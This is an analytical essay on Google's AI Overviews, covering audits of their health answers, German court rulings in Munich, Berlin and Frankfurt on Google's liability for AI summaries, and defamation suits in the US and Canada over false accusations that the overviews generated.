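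This weakens the defence that readers can always check the citations. A patient who opens every link can tell whether the pages support Google's overview, but in this audit faithful overviews were no more accurate or complete than unfaithful ones. Citations also can't draw attention to a warning that the overview left out, because they are attached only to sentences it includes.

Opening the links can still help, mainly because the patient then reads a whole page. Someone who visits a hospital's website to confirm one number may find a warning that the overview left out. Ranked links always required this reading, but few people who see an overview do it.

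The correlation is also limited because it compares whole overviews, and errors in both measurements could hide a modest relationship. An individual unsupported sentence may well be more likely to be false than a supported one. Among the shorter questions, the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.06.

The researchers nevertheless recommend teaching people to check health claims against the cited pages. This advice is harmless, but their results suggest it would catch fewer errors than one might hope. Of the overviews on questions the researchers classed as high-risk, 17.6% cited no sources to check, compared with 6.4% on low-risk questions. Long questions account for much of that gap. Among shorter questions, the figures were 7.5% and 4.3%.

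### Pregnancy and baby care

Hu and colleagues used questions much closer to everyday searches. In April 2025 they ran 1,508 queries about pregnancy and baby care on Google, all based on real Bing searches. People rather than language models judged the answers. Overviews appeared for 84% of the queries and featured snippets for about a third.

Overviews and snippets were inconsistent in a third of the 322 pairs, but they flatly contradicted each other, with one saying yes and the other no, in only 1.8%. In 18.7% they gave different numbers, such as ages or amounts, and the remaining inconsistent pairs differed in other ways, such as on how serious a risk was. Readers who looked only at the highlighted text would have met an inconsistency more often, in 40.7% of pairs.

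One contradiction was about whether pregnant women can eat feta cheese. Feta can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause a miscarriage. A woman who saw both answers would at least have known that something was wrong and might have asked her doctor. Most people who get an overview see no snippet beside it, so they have no contradiction to warn them.

Only 11% of overviews and 7% of snippets suggested consulting a health professional. Hu and colleagues call this concerning but acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which questions need such advice. Many questions don't need it, and if Google told people to see a doctor after every question about baby teeth, they would soon stop reading the warning. The overviews, which Google generates, were slightly more cautious than the snippets, which it quotes, so this failing began before language models.

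The researchers also tested whether overviews repeat the slant of the question, as Google's old snippets about reptiles had done. They wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of 157 questions, such as whether juice is "safe" or "unsafe" for infants. All three versions produced an overview for 118 questions, and among these the researchers found no clear evidence that the wording changed the tone of the answer.

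The code of the results pages also contained 157 overviews that Google had generated but not displayed. These were worse than the displayed ones. About 16% had little relevance to the query, compared with 1% of those displayed, and where a snippet was also present, only 31% were consistent with it, compared with 67%. Many of the hidden overviews included anti-abortion or anti-vaccination content. Google was evidently already withholding some health answers, and it seems to have chosen fairly well which ones to withhold.

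### Should Google hold overviews to its standard for health pages?

*Does the Citation Matter?* ends by proposing that Google hold overviews to at least the standard it uses to rank health information, perhaps by having Gemini prefer academic and government websites. When a question is too complex or risky, the paper recommends showing no overview or referring the reader to a doctor.

Google already applies its "Your Money or Your Life" rules to other people's health pages. The AI summaries it writes itself and places above those pages should meet at least the same standard.

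But better sources alone would probably not help much. The researchers measured source quality in two ways, and neither correlated strongly with the overviews' scores (0.10 and −0.05). A model can also misread an excellent source, as Google's did with the historians' book about Obama.

Google would do better to apply its rater guidelines to the wording of the overview. A page with the advice about pancreatic cancer would deserve the Lowest rating, and an overview with the same advice could be rated the same way. Reviewers would need specific guidance from clinicians on what to look for, because a general check for errors would miss too much.

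The researchers call withholding overviews "an easy step". Switching one off is easy, but knowing when to do it is harder. Google missed other wordings of the liver question, and a question about feta doesn't look dangerous. The riskiest subjects are not always those on which overviews perform worst either, as some of the categories in the audit show:

| Type of question | Points earned for accuracy and completeness | Contained an error that physicians had named |
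|---|---|---|
| Emergencies that need a referral | 62.0% | 13.0% |
| Questions without a certain answer | 47.1% | 27.5% |
| Questions that need the right level of detail | 36.3% | 35.4% |
| Questions that depend on local conditions | 19.5% | 18.3% |

(The last column covers only overviews for which physicians had named such an error.)

If Google hid AI overviews for every search that sounded like an emergency, it would remove many answers that correctly told people to get help. It would make more sense to withhold overviews where tests show they often mislead, such as on questions where an oversimplified answer leaves out something crucial.

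Withholding AI overviews also has drawbacks. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) points out that AI answers explain medicine in plain language, are available at any hour, and help people who face language or literacy barriers. Someone who gets no overview may open a good hospital page, but may also pick a poor blog or ask the same question in AI Mode.

These harms are hard to weigh because no one outside Google can see what happens after people read the answers. Menczer argues that when AI guidance harms someone, there is no record outside the platform and no channel for reporting it, so independent researchers cannot measure the consequences. The Guardian's reporters found bad answers but had no way to count the patients who had followed them.

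In November 2026 British health charities asked their government to address this problem. Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information* reports that 115 charities and organisations signed its open letter. According to Liver UK (2026), a signatory, the letter asks Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, for safety standards and proper monitoring of how AI-generated information affects patient safety and health inequalities. Without outside monitoring, Google would decide for itself which health answers are good enough to show, much as it did when its own clinicians reviewed the Guardian's examples.

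## Two German courts, two answers: Munich and Berlin, 2026

German courts had long required Google to act on a link or an autocomplete suggestion only after a complaint. On 28 May 2026, judges in Munich declined to treat AI Overviews the same way and held Google directly liable for overviews that associated two publishers with scams. Four days later, judges in Berlin rejected a perfume company's claim over similar summaries, which they described as search results in a new format. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, compares the two decisions. The decisions differ, but most of the apparent conflict arises because the judges were answering different legal questions.

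### Two publishers and the word "scam"

One of the Munich publishers runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The other, its subsidiary, publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. When somebody typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam).

The German text of the judgment, LG München I (2026), reproduces the Google overview that appeared for this search on 20 January 2026. ("LG" stands for Landgericht, a regional court.) The overview began with "Yes" and said that Verlagshaus24, or "GeraMont Verlag" (a misspelling), was known for dubious business practices. It then listed the features of the "alleged scam": customers supposedly took out paid subscriptions without realising it, heard from debt collectors if they didn't pay, couldn't open digital content they had paid for, and couldn't reach anyone by telephone.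 The company supposedly kept changing its name to make itself harder to identify. The overview then recommended refusing unjustified demands, objecting by registered letter, and finding a specialist lawyer.

Six days later, the same search produced a different overview with a new accusation that the company had billed people for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls that many of them could not remember.

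Google's model had apparently mixed up the publishers with other businesses. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about another company and did not mention either publisher. The publishers submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection with the companies named in the overviews, and Google offered no evidence of one. The advice made the mistake worse, because a customer who followed it might have refused to pay a legitimate bill.

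On 2 February the publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter by post and email. In Germany, claimants usually send such a letter before suing, to get the recipient to promise not to repeat the violation and to accept a penalty if it does. Google answered the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a similar overview still appeared, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

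Meanwhile, Google began showing other overviews for the search, some with a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. So Google's system could produce a correct answer from roughly the same web content, but the publishers could not know how long the correct answers would last.

### Google's defence: the overview reflects the web

Google argued that it was at most an indirect interferer because it had only displayed other people's information automatically in response to a search. It said the complaints had not shown it an obvious violation, because it could not tell whether the publishers were linked to the other companies and the letter did not explain why the remaining claims were untrue.

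Google also pointed to reviews and forum posts about the publishers, in which customers complained of subscriptions they had paid for and not received, unfriendly service, unjustified reminders, and changes of name and web address. Google therefore argued that the overviews were based on information from third-party websites and were not recognisably unlawful.

This defence is partly persuasive. A search engine should help people find public complaints from a company's customers, and a summary that left them out would also be misleading. But the defence could not explain the link to companies that the publishers had nothing to do with.

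Even for the other claims, the judges did not accept anonymous reviews as proof. Because the accusations could seriously damage a business, German law required Google to show that they were probably true. The reviews mostly concerned poor service rather than luring people into subscriptions they didn't know about. The judges added that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked the claims at all.

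Google lost this case partly because it could not substantiate what its own software had written. A newspaper that accused a shop of fraud would face the same burden. Under the notice rule for links, Google had never needed to know whether an accusation was true before displaying a link to it.

### What the judges banned and what they refused

The order bans eight statements about the owner of Verlagshaus24 and seven about its subsidiary, as they appeared in the overviews. If Google repeats one, it faces a fine of up to €250,000 per violation, or its managers face up to six months in detention. Google must also pay 80% of the court costs. The order awards no damages.

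The publishers did not have to prove that Google was at fault, because people can demand that a violation of their rights stop even if it was an innocent mistake. Removing the original text did not help Google either. Google had not signed the promise that the lawyers asked for, and the judges thought the algorithms might well produce the same claims again. This is a sensible way to treat a system that writes a fresh answer each time, since a claim that disappears from an overview may return in a later version, unlike an article that a newspaper has deleted.

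Two requests failed. The publishers wanted the court to ban the statement that they work with a particular debt collection agency, but the judges did not think it damaging enough to make Google prove it was true, and the publishers had not shown that it was false.

The publishers also objected to the statement that they sell subscriptions and collect debts by dubious means. According to the judges, neither overview contained it, and a reader could at most have inferred it from the rest. This looks like an oversight, because the copy of the 20 January overview in the judgment ends with a warning to be extremely careful with Verlagshaus24, which it describes as a known scheme that did those two things. The judges may have thought the sentence described the scheme and not the publishers, but they did not say so.

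### Why the overview was Google's own statement

In an Oxford law blog post, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, Vetrugno calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The judges started from an established test, under which a search engine operator is a direct interferer if a sensible average user would think it had adopted the content as its own, and an indirect one if it only helps people find other people's content. The BGH had advised caution before concluding that someone had adopted what others wrote.

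The Munich judges avoided most of that difficulty by finding that the overviews were new statements. Their reasoning, in an English translation of the judgment (Munich Regional Court I, 2026), is roughly as follows.

Google's system wrote the overviews in its own words and structure. They answered the query with "Yes", sorted the accusations under headings, and included instructions for readers. No cited page was organised this way. Google was responsible for the result because it had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence the algorithms.

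The model did more than reword its sources. If it had only reworded them, one could reasonably object that every summary uses new words, and that a faithful paraphrase of a web page adds nothing for which the page's author isn't already responsible.

The judges gave the most weight to the fact that some claims appeared on none of the cited pages. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies or mentioned frequent changes between their names. The judges also noted that an ordinary list of results would have been very unlikely to put the law firm's article first, because it had nothing to do with the publishers. The claims therefore seem to be Google's own.

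The BGH had excused search engines from examining linked pages partly because they have no contact with the authors and can't easily investigate the facts. But the Munich judges reasoned that Google can check an overview without contacting anyone, by comparing the text with the pages it is based on, if necessary by automatic means.

This comparison would have caught the confusion between the companies, but it tests only whether the sources support the summary. If the law firm itself had named the wrong publisher, the false accusation would have passed Google's check. The judges did not say how much further Google would have to look in that case, although their treatment of the anonymous reviews suggests that finding a source isn't always enough.

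**People can use the web without AI Overviews.** The BGH had spared search engines partly because the internet would be unusable without them. The Munich judges said the ordinary links already make the flood of data manageable, so overviews aren't essential, though many people may find them convenient. Google had claimed at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it didn't explain why or offer evidence.

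The argument is weaker than it appears, because people could also search without autocomplete, and the BGH still let Google wait for a complaint before acting on that feature. The source of the offending idea distinguishes the two cases better. Autocomplete displayed combinations of words that users had typed, whereas the Munich overviews went well beyond suggesting "scam" and presented the allegation as true.

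**Otherwise the victims would have nobody to sue.** The publishers could not get an injunction against the law firm or the other websites, since none of them had made the false claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, it could ignore any false claim that took some investigation to disprove, and nobody would be answerable for any damage the claim did to a company.

This seems to me the most persuasive reason after the missing sources, though it has a limit. If a customer did write the damaging claim in a review, the company can in principle pursue them, provided it can identify them.

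**The chance to check the links was no defence.** Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can open the sources. The judges accepted that this might be true. But German courts have long held publishers responsible for a headline that makes complete sense by itself, even if the article corrects it, because some people read only the front page. The judges applied the same reasoning to an overview that gave a complete answer with no hint that it might be unreliable. They also noted that Google's argument conflicted with the purpose of overviews, which is to save people time, because they would save very little if everyone had to open every link.

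Pew found that people rarely click the sources in an AI summary, which supports the judges on this point. The publishers' customers may have been more careful, since a fraud warning is worth checking, but the first cited source would have puzzled anyone who opened it.

### Did Google need a complaint first?

The Munich judges called Google a direct interferer, which normally means it is liable even if nobody has complained. But in one passage they wrote that it might be worth considering whether Google should have to check a particular overview only after somebody has pointed out that it may be unlawful. They didn't need to decide this, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's own form, and Google had still not compared the overview with its sources.

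Even if Google may wait for a complaint, the judges said, it can't act only on violations that are obvious at first glance. It has to check the sources to find out whether the complaint is right.

SKW Schwarz, a law firm, takes the broader reading, on which a provider is in principle liable as if it had written the AI's text. That fits the court's conclusion. On the narrower reading, the practical change from the old rule is smaller because a complaint still starts the process, though Google must do some real work when it arrives. Either reading would have been enough to decide this case. A company that finds a false accusation about itself in an overview would be wise to complain at once.

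### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online intermediaries. Articles 4 to 6 protect companies that transmit, temporarily store or host information for other people. Under Article 6, for example, a hosting company is not liable for illegal material a user has stored with it if it doesn't know about the material and removes it quickly once it does. The publishers argued that Google could not use these protections for text that its own AI had put together.

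The judges agreed, for two separate reasons. First, the DSA did not prevent an injunction, because Article 6(4) lets national courts order a provider to end or prevent a violation even if the provider is otherwise protected. Second, Google could not claim the protection of Article 6(1), because it had done more than host information. For the same reason, it could not rely on the notice-and-takedown rule for search engines.

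The first answer would have been enough here. The second could matter more in a later case about damages, because Article 6(4) covers only orders to stop, not compensation. The judges gave it only one sentence, so a higher court would probably want to examine it more closely.

Two other EU laws did not help either side. The General Data Protection Regulation protects the data of natural persons, so it does not cover the publishers, which are companies. The AI Act, as far as it was in force, only allowed people to complain to a regulator and did not affect their existing rights.

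### An opinion that nobody held

The judges classed the overviews' central accusation, that the publishers were known for dubious practices and that people saw them as a scam, as an opinion rather than a statement of fact. German law strongly protects opinions, even harsh or unreasonable ones, so this could have spared Google from liability.

In LG München I, the opinion in Google's AI overview did not outweigh the publishers' reputation, for two reasons. First, the opinion rested mainly on a supposed link with other companies, which the judges had to treat as untrue. Second, an algorithm produced it, rather than a person who had formed a conviction about Verlagshaus24 and wanted to share it. The judges therefore gave the overview less weight, as it was mainly part of Google's business and only secondarily, if at all, a contribution to public debate.

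In *Search King*, an American court protected a calculated ranking as Google's opinion. The Munich judges also spoke of an opinion, but gave it less weight because a machine had generated it. Google is therefore responsible for the overview as a speaker would be, but has less freedom of expression.

There is a good case for that, though it may sound unfair to Google. Freedom of opinion protects people who want to say what they think, and nobody at Google had a view on Verlagshaus24. It is harder to say whether the sentence counts as an opinion at all if nobody holds it. It would be simpler to ask what facts a reader would infer from the sentence and whether they are true, which is close to what the judges did.

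### Berlin: the perfume case

The Berlin case concerned "Duftzwillinge" (fragrance twins), cheaper perfumes that imitate the scent of well-known ones. The applicant belongs to a perfume and cosmetics group and sells several brands through selected retailers. LG Berlin II (2026) does not name the parties, but the respondent is a Dublin company whose search engine has functions called "Übersicht mit KI" and "KI Modus", the German names of AI Overviews and AI Mode.

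When a user asked for fragrance twins of a particular branded perfume, Google's AI overview listed suppliers of imitations and linked to their websites. Advertisements for the original perfumes and for imitations sometimes appeared above the overview under the heading "Sponsored products". The applicant wanted Google to stop using its brand names in this way and brought claims under EU trade mark law and German unfair competition law. The judges rejected both claims on 1 June 2026.

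EU trade mark law restricts how other companies may use a protected name for their goods. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a company "uses" a name only if it has some control over the use and the name is part of its own commercial communication. In 2010 the Court found that Google did not itself use brand names when it let advertisers choose them as keywords, even though the advertisers paid for this. In a 2022 case about Louboutin, it said that an online marketplace may be using a brand if an ordinary customer could think the marketplace itself was selling the goods.

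The Berlin judges thought it far-fetched that anybody would connect Google's search function with the perfumes in this way, and that seems right. People who ask Google for a cheaper version of an expensive perfume don't think Google makes or sells it. The advertisements did not change this, because Google doesn't itself use a name by selling advertising space to someone who does.

The unfair competition claim failed because the applicant sells perfume and Google runs a search engine, so they don't compete. The overviews might help the makers of imitations, but the judges considered this only a side effect. Google was not paid for the links in the text and had no share in the sales, and the applicant had not shown that the AI favoured Google's advertising customers.

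### "A new search result format"

Although their earlier reasoning was enough to decide the case, the Berlin judges also considered whose content the summaries were. In their view, Google did not present the texts as its own, adopt them or visibly take responsibility for them. A reasonably attentive user, they reasoned, understands that Google has merely created a new search result format in which AI summarises the results, and "does not expect" Google to create content of its own. The judges inferred this from the many links, extracts and preview images, and from the overview's position above the ordinary results. They thought users would understand this even if the AI did not expressly refer to the source text.

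They also found that Google does not control what the summaries contain. The content depended on which information published by third parties matched the user's query, according to patterns the AI had recognised. They wrote that Google had no influence on the choice of sources.

The last statement is hard to accept literally, because Google builds the ranking systems, trains the model and decides how the two work together. The judges may have meant only that Google doesn't steer the AI towards particular sellers, since they went on to say that nothing suggested a preference for its advertisers. That would make sense in a trade mark case, but it would poorly describe the Munich overviews, where the decisive claim did not depend on what any third party had published about the publishers.

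The applicant also made clear that it was not accusing Google of ignoring a complaint about someone else's violation. The Berlin judges therefore had no reason to examine notice-based liability, and their decision doesn't show what Google must do after someone reports a violation.

### Do the two rulings conflict?

| | Munich | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Field of law | A company's right to its reputation | Trade marks and unfair competition |
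| Complaint | False accusations | Brand names in lists of imitations |
| Did the sources support the text? | Not the link to the other companies | Apparently yes |
| Whose content was it? | Google's | Third parties', in a new format |
| Who controlled it? | Google, through its algorithms | Mainly the authors of the web pages |
| Result | Largely granted | Rejected |

Google could be the author of both overviews and still lose in Munich and win in Berlin. Suppose a fashion magazine wrote a list of cheap perfumes that smell like famous ones. If it falsely accused a perfume maker of fraud on the same page, it would be responsible for the accusation. But readers wouldn't think the magazine was selling the perfumes, so the Berlin judges' main objection to the trade mark claim would still apply.

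The facts also differed. In Munich, the worst claim had no source, whereas nobody in Berlin seems to have argued that the AI had invented anything. The Berlin summaries drew on websites that compared the imitations with the branded perfumes, and the applicant objected to Google repeating the comparison.

Under the Munich judgment, Google can be liable for more than what its model makes up. The judges accepted that some of the complaints, such as ignored letters and missing digital content, might have come from customer reviews. They still held that Google had adopted those complaints, because it had used them to formulate statements that did not appear in those words in the reviews. If this is right, having a source for a damaging claim doesn't necessarily protect Google, though it probably would under the Berlin judges' view of what a summary is.

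The two courts disagreed mainly about what an ordinary reader takes Google to be saying. Both asked how a reasonable user would understand a summary with links. The Berlin court thought the links showed the user that the content came from others, while the Munich court thought they only gave the user a chance to discover that Google was wrong. Neither court cited a survey or an experiment on the point.

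Both descriptions of the reader may be partly true. Someone who reads an overview probably knows that the information came from the web, just as a newspaper reader knows that the reporter spoke to other people, but may still see the overview as more than quotation. When the answer begins with "Yes" and recommends a lawyer, it is natural to think that Google, or at least its system, has reached a conclusion. A list of perfume sellers with a link beside each name is much closer to a page of search results.

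So a court might do better to look at the particular text than to ask what overviews are in general. The Berlin judges' description fits many lists of products and websites, and the Munich judges' description fits most direct answers to a question. The Berlin judges went too far when they suggested that users never expect Google to produce its own content, but their decision did not depend on that suggestion.

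### Frankfurt: a false answer as unfair obstruction

A Frankfurt court had dealt with an AI Overview earlier, on 10 September 2025 (case 2-06 O 271/25). A group of doctors objected to how Google's overview described penis enlargement surgery. Because the statement was about the procedure, not the doctors, they could not easily claim that Google had damaged their reputation. They relied instead on competition law, which restricts how a dominant company may treat other businesses.

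The surgeons lost because the judges found the overview "ultimately not false" when read as a whole, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit*. This is a fair way to judge a text, but it assumes that people read all of it. Someone who stops after the first lines of a medical overview may be left with a mistaken belief that the rest would have corrected.

The judges nevertheless acknowledged Google's dominant position in search and accepted that overviews can affect competition by reducing clicks on websites. They thought it "entirely possible" that an objectively incorrect overview could unfairly obstruct other businesses. For example, a clinic with an accurate page may lose readers to Google's inaccurate summary of the same subject.

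heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* concludes that companies can now use antitrust law against false AI texts. That is somewhat optimistic, since the doctors lost and the judges only described a possibility. But the idea is important because it could reach false statements that are not about anybody in particular, which the law of reputation can't. It would still help businesses, and not the patient who believed the overview.

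In September 2025, Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI (324 O 461/25) after its chatbot Grok stated on the social network X that taxpayers' money funded Campact, a German campaign group. The Berlin judges' argument about a new search result format would have done little to help xAI, because Grok's statement did not appear with a list of search results.

### Google's appeal

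Google said of the Munich decision, "We disagree with the ruling and plan to appeal," as quoted by Xpert.Digital. The appeal goes to the Munich Higher Regional Court, which can review both the facts and the law.

The Munich order binds only Google and protects only the two publishers. Other regional courts are free to disagree, as the Berlin judges did within a week. The Munich judges also decided on the quick and limited evidence that German courts accept in urgent cases, so when they called a claim untrue, they meant that Google had not shown it was plausibly true. Some reports made the decision sound more final. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, wrote for DW that the judges had found tech giants themselves responsible for the content of AI answers.

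The order is also provisional. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* notes that a court can still review it in full proceedings unless Google accepts it as final. German law does not allow appeals to the BGH in interim cases, so only a full lawsuit could let the BGH decide whether Google may wait for a complaint about an overview before acting, as it may with links and autocomplete.

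## Defamation suits in the United States and Canada

The Munich judges held Google liable largely because they regarded its overviews as Google's own statements. An American plaintiff must also show that the statements are Google's own, because a federal statute protects Google from liability for information provided by others. The plaintiff must then usually prove that Google was at fault, which is hard when software wrote the sentence and nobody read it. Bensinger, in *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?*, counts at least six American defamation suits over AI-generated content in two years, including one by a solar company in Minnesota.

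### A lawsuit that nobody had filed

Wolf River Electric sells and installs solar panels. Around 2 September 2024, its employees discovered a Google AI overview saying that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company, which he had never done. The complaint that began the company's case, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), reproduces the overview, which opened with "According to recent news reports" and accused the company of misleading customers about savings, pressuring them, and tricking them into contracts with hidden fees.

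Google cited four pages:

- The attorney general's announcement, in April 2022, of a real lawsuit against other solar businesses. It named ten parties, and Wolf River was not among them.
- A KROC News article about the same lawsuit, which did not mention Wolf River either.
- A customer review on the website Angie's List, with nothing about the attorney general.
- A Minnesota Star Tribune article about homeowners who complained of huge hidden fees. Wolf River says the article did not report any lawsuit against it by the attorney general.

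Wolf River stresses that its name never appears in the announcement or the KROC article, but it doesn't claim this about the Star Tribune article. Google's model may well have taken the company's name from that article and linked it to the attorney general's lawsuit.

Autocomplete made things worse. Google suggested several searches about a lawsuit to people who typed the company's name, and the resulting overviews contradicted each other:

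| Suggested search | Lawsuit described in the overview |
|---|---|
| "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" | Filed in 2022 against Wolf River and other solar companies |
| "Wolf River Electric lawsuit update today" | Filed in April 2022 and still going on |
| "Wolf River Electric sued by Attorney General" | Filed in March 2024 against lenders, including Wolf River |
| "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement" | Against lenders, including Wolf River, with over $300,000 already returned to consumers |

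Wolf River doesn't lend money. A customer who ran all four searches might have realised that something was wrong, but most people would have stopped after one. Some of the overviews gave the attorney general's telephone number for reporting bad companies, and a customer who called it could have learned the truth.

### What Wolf River says it lost

Late in 2024, the company's sales staff noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts. Bensinger reports that former customers said they had learned from Google about a settlement with the attorney general, and that managers tried to correct the claims with Google's tools but failed.

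In March 2025 one customer asked about the lawsuit and cancelled a $150,000 contract even though the chief executive said the lawsuit did not exist. The decision was understandable, because a company that had cheated its customers would probably have denied it too, and the customer had no reason to think Google was biased.

Wolf River served its complaint on 14 March 2025 with a letter claiming losses of $24.7 million for 2024. By June it estimated damages of $110 million to $210 million. The company has an interest in high figures, and AI Overviews existed for only seven and a half months of 2024, so it will need to show in detail how they caused such large losses. Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025) reports that four of the company's officers are also suing, and that the plaintiffs seek removal of the statements.

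So far the two sides have argued mainly about which court should hear the case. Wolf River sued in a state court in Ramsey County, and Google moved the case to federal court on 9 June 2025. Google could do this because the parties came from different states and more than $75,000 was at stake, but it had to act within thirty days of learning the amount. *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes the decision of 9 January 2026. Judge Jeffrey Bryan held that Google had learned the amount from the letter of March 2025 and had therefore acted too late, and he sent the case back to state court. No court appears to have ruled since then on whether Google defamed the company.

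According to the same post, Wolf River has a considerably stronger case than some earlier plaintiffs because it is apparently not a public figure and has evidence of real losses.

### Ashley MacIsaac's cancelled concert

In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community in Nova Scotia, cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after people complained about what they had read in AI Overview. The Daily Beast's *Fiddler Sues Google After A.I. Wrongly Calls Him a Sex Offender* lists the false claims in AI Overview, which were that MacIsaac had sexually assaulted a woman, tried to lure a child online, and committed another violent assault, and that he was on the national sex offender registry for life.

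Happy Mag's *Google AI wrongly claimed a Canadian fiddler was a sex offender* reports that the First Nation later apologised to MacIsaac. He said the false label gave him a "tangible fear" of going on stage. He is suing Google in Ontario's Superior Court for $1.5 million, divided equally between general, aggravated and punitive damages, and accuses it of being "cavalier and indifferent". The lawsuit was still ongoing in June 2026 (Schneier and Sanders, 2026, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*).

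MacIsaac has an easier task than an American plaintiff. In Ontario, a defamation plaintiff must show that the words would damage his reputation, referred to him, and reached someone else. He doesn't have to prove that Google was careless. Google would then need a defence, such as truth or responsible reporting on a matter of public interest. Truth seems hopeless as a defence here, and it is hard to see how Google could claim responsible reporting when nobody did any reporting. Canada also has no statute quite like the one that protects American search engines.

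### Is a summary somebody else's information?

Section 230, the American statute that protected Google in *O'Kroley*, covers only "information provided by another information content provider". It defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Google could therefore lose its protection if it helped to create a false statement, even if it drew on other people's pages.

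Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the question of whether Section 230 protects AI-generated content in February 2023, during the US Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's video recommendations. He said that artificial intelligence generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and is not protected. Lawyers often cite this remark, but he offered it as the premise of a question and told the lawyer arguing before him to assume it was right. The Court decided the case that May without interpreting Section 230.

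The opposite view relies on the same words. Section 230 expressly covers providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest" content, and a summary is a digest in the ordinary sense. Jess Miers, who now teaches law, argued in 2023 that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT, since its answers depend on users' prompts and on material that other people wrote. On this view, an AI Overview is a more elaborate version of the extract in *O'Kroley*, and the people who wrote the web pages still provided the information.

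This argument works well for a faithful summary. If a newspaper had wrongly reported that the attorney general was suing Wolf River, and Google had condensed the report, the newspaper would have provided the false information. The argument is weak here because no source had provided the claim that Google showed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* (2026) notes that AI libel suits usually involve claims missing from the sources. It describes *Murray v. Alphabet*, in which a Utah man says Google's overview linked him to sex crimes that no other source mentioned. He says strangers confronted him in shops and his house cleaners stopped coming.

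If courts drew the line there, Section 230 would in effect require overviews to be grounded in their sources, but not accurate. Google would be protected when an overview correctly repeated a source's false claim, but could be liable if it misstated what the source said.

Google has not always relied on Section 230. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing in Delaware Superior Court over false statements by Google's AI tools. Google's motion to dismiss argued instead that he had not adequately alleged damages, publication to other people, or the required degree of fault. For the purposes of the motion, Google assumed that an AI output "can be defamatory". It may have doubted that Section 230 would work, or it may be saving the argument for later.

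### Fault as an accuracy standard

American defamation law does not punish every false statement. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court introduced the "actual malice" rule, which now applies to public officials and public figures who sue. They must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, but they do not have to prove spite.

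A private person can usually win by proving negligence, meaning the publisher took less care than a reasonable one would have. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Court let states choose their own standard for private plaintiffs, provided they did not impose liability without fault. It also required these plaintiffs to prove actual malice to recover presumed damages, which are awarded without proof of harm. Later cases limited this requirement to matters of public concern, but it could matter to Wolf River, whose letter claimed presumed damages in addition to lost sales.

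Both are standards of care. If a publisher makes a mistake that reasonable care would not have prevented, even a private person may have no remedy.

If a newspaper had printed the story about Wolf River, a lawyer trying to prove negligence could ask why the reporter had not called the attorney general's office. No reporter worked on the overview, so the court would have to examine the people who designed the system and decided to show its answers. It would ask which mistakes they could have foreseen and how much it would have cost to prevent them.

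Google could have foreseen this kind of mistake. More than three months before Wolf River found the overviews, Google had learned from the answer about Obama's religion that its model could produce a false statement from a reliable source. It could also have used software to check whether the cited pages connected Wolf River with the accusation. Two of the four pages did not contain the company's name.

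Google could reply that such software is expensive to run on billions of overviews and rejects many true statements, as HallOumi did in the audit of health answers. But Google could run the check only on overviews that accuse a named person or company of a crime or fraud, and withhold those that fail. This seems like a reasonable precaution, since such overviews are probably a small share of the total.

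A negligence case would also let Wolf River demand Google's internal test results, which might show how often Google expected overviews to make false accusations. Outsiders have had no way to find this out.

Starbuck and Google agree, at least for the motion to dismiss, that he is a public figure, so he must prove actual malice. The Delaware judge said that when a company is the defendant, the plaintiff must ultimately prove that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. Google's employees can't know that an overview is false if none of them has seen it.

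A plaintiff might argue that Google is reckless enough to be liable because it knows its model sometimes invents things. Mark Walters, an American radio host, made a similar argument against OpenAI. Lambert recounts in *Defamation in the AI Age* that ChatGPT told a journalist, Fred Riehl, that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool even though it knew ChatGPT could make things up. A Georgia court ruled against him in May 2025. It found no evidence that anybody at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false. Riehl had also not believed the answer and quickly established that it was wrong.

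A company that publishes millions of statements without reading any of them may not be acting with actual malice, even though an editor who doubts a story and prints it anyway may be. The U.S. Supreme Court wanted to protect people who make honest mistakes while discussing public affairs, but the same rule could give a company that publishes AI summaries a reason not to look at them.

### What changes after a complaint

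A complaint can give the company the knowledge it lacked. James Keene, an author, served 17 months in prison over marijuana. World Journal's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗* reports that his time there with a suspected serial killer inspired the television series *Black Bird*. Keene says Google's overviews stated in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence, and later that the sentence was for murdering three women. Google may have confused him with the other prisoner.

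Keene says he complained to Google twice that month and again after another false statement in June. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) quotes his allegation that Google apologised privately and called the statements an "unknown error". But he says that on 15 June 2026 an overview again stated that he was serving a life sentence. Later overviews allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin".

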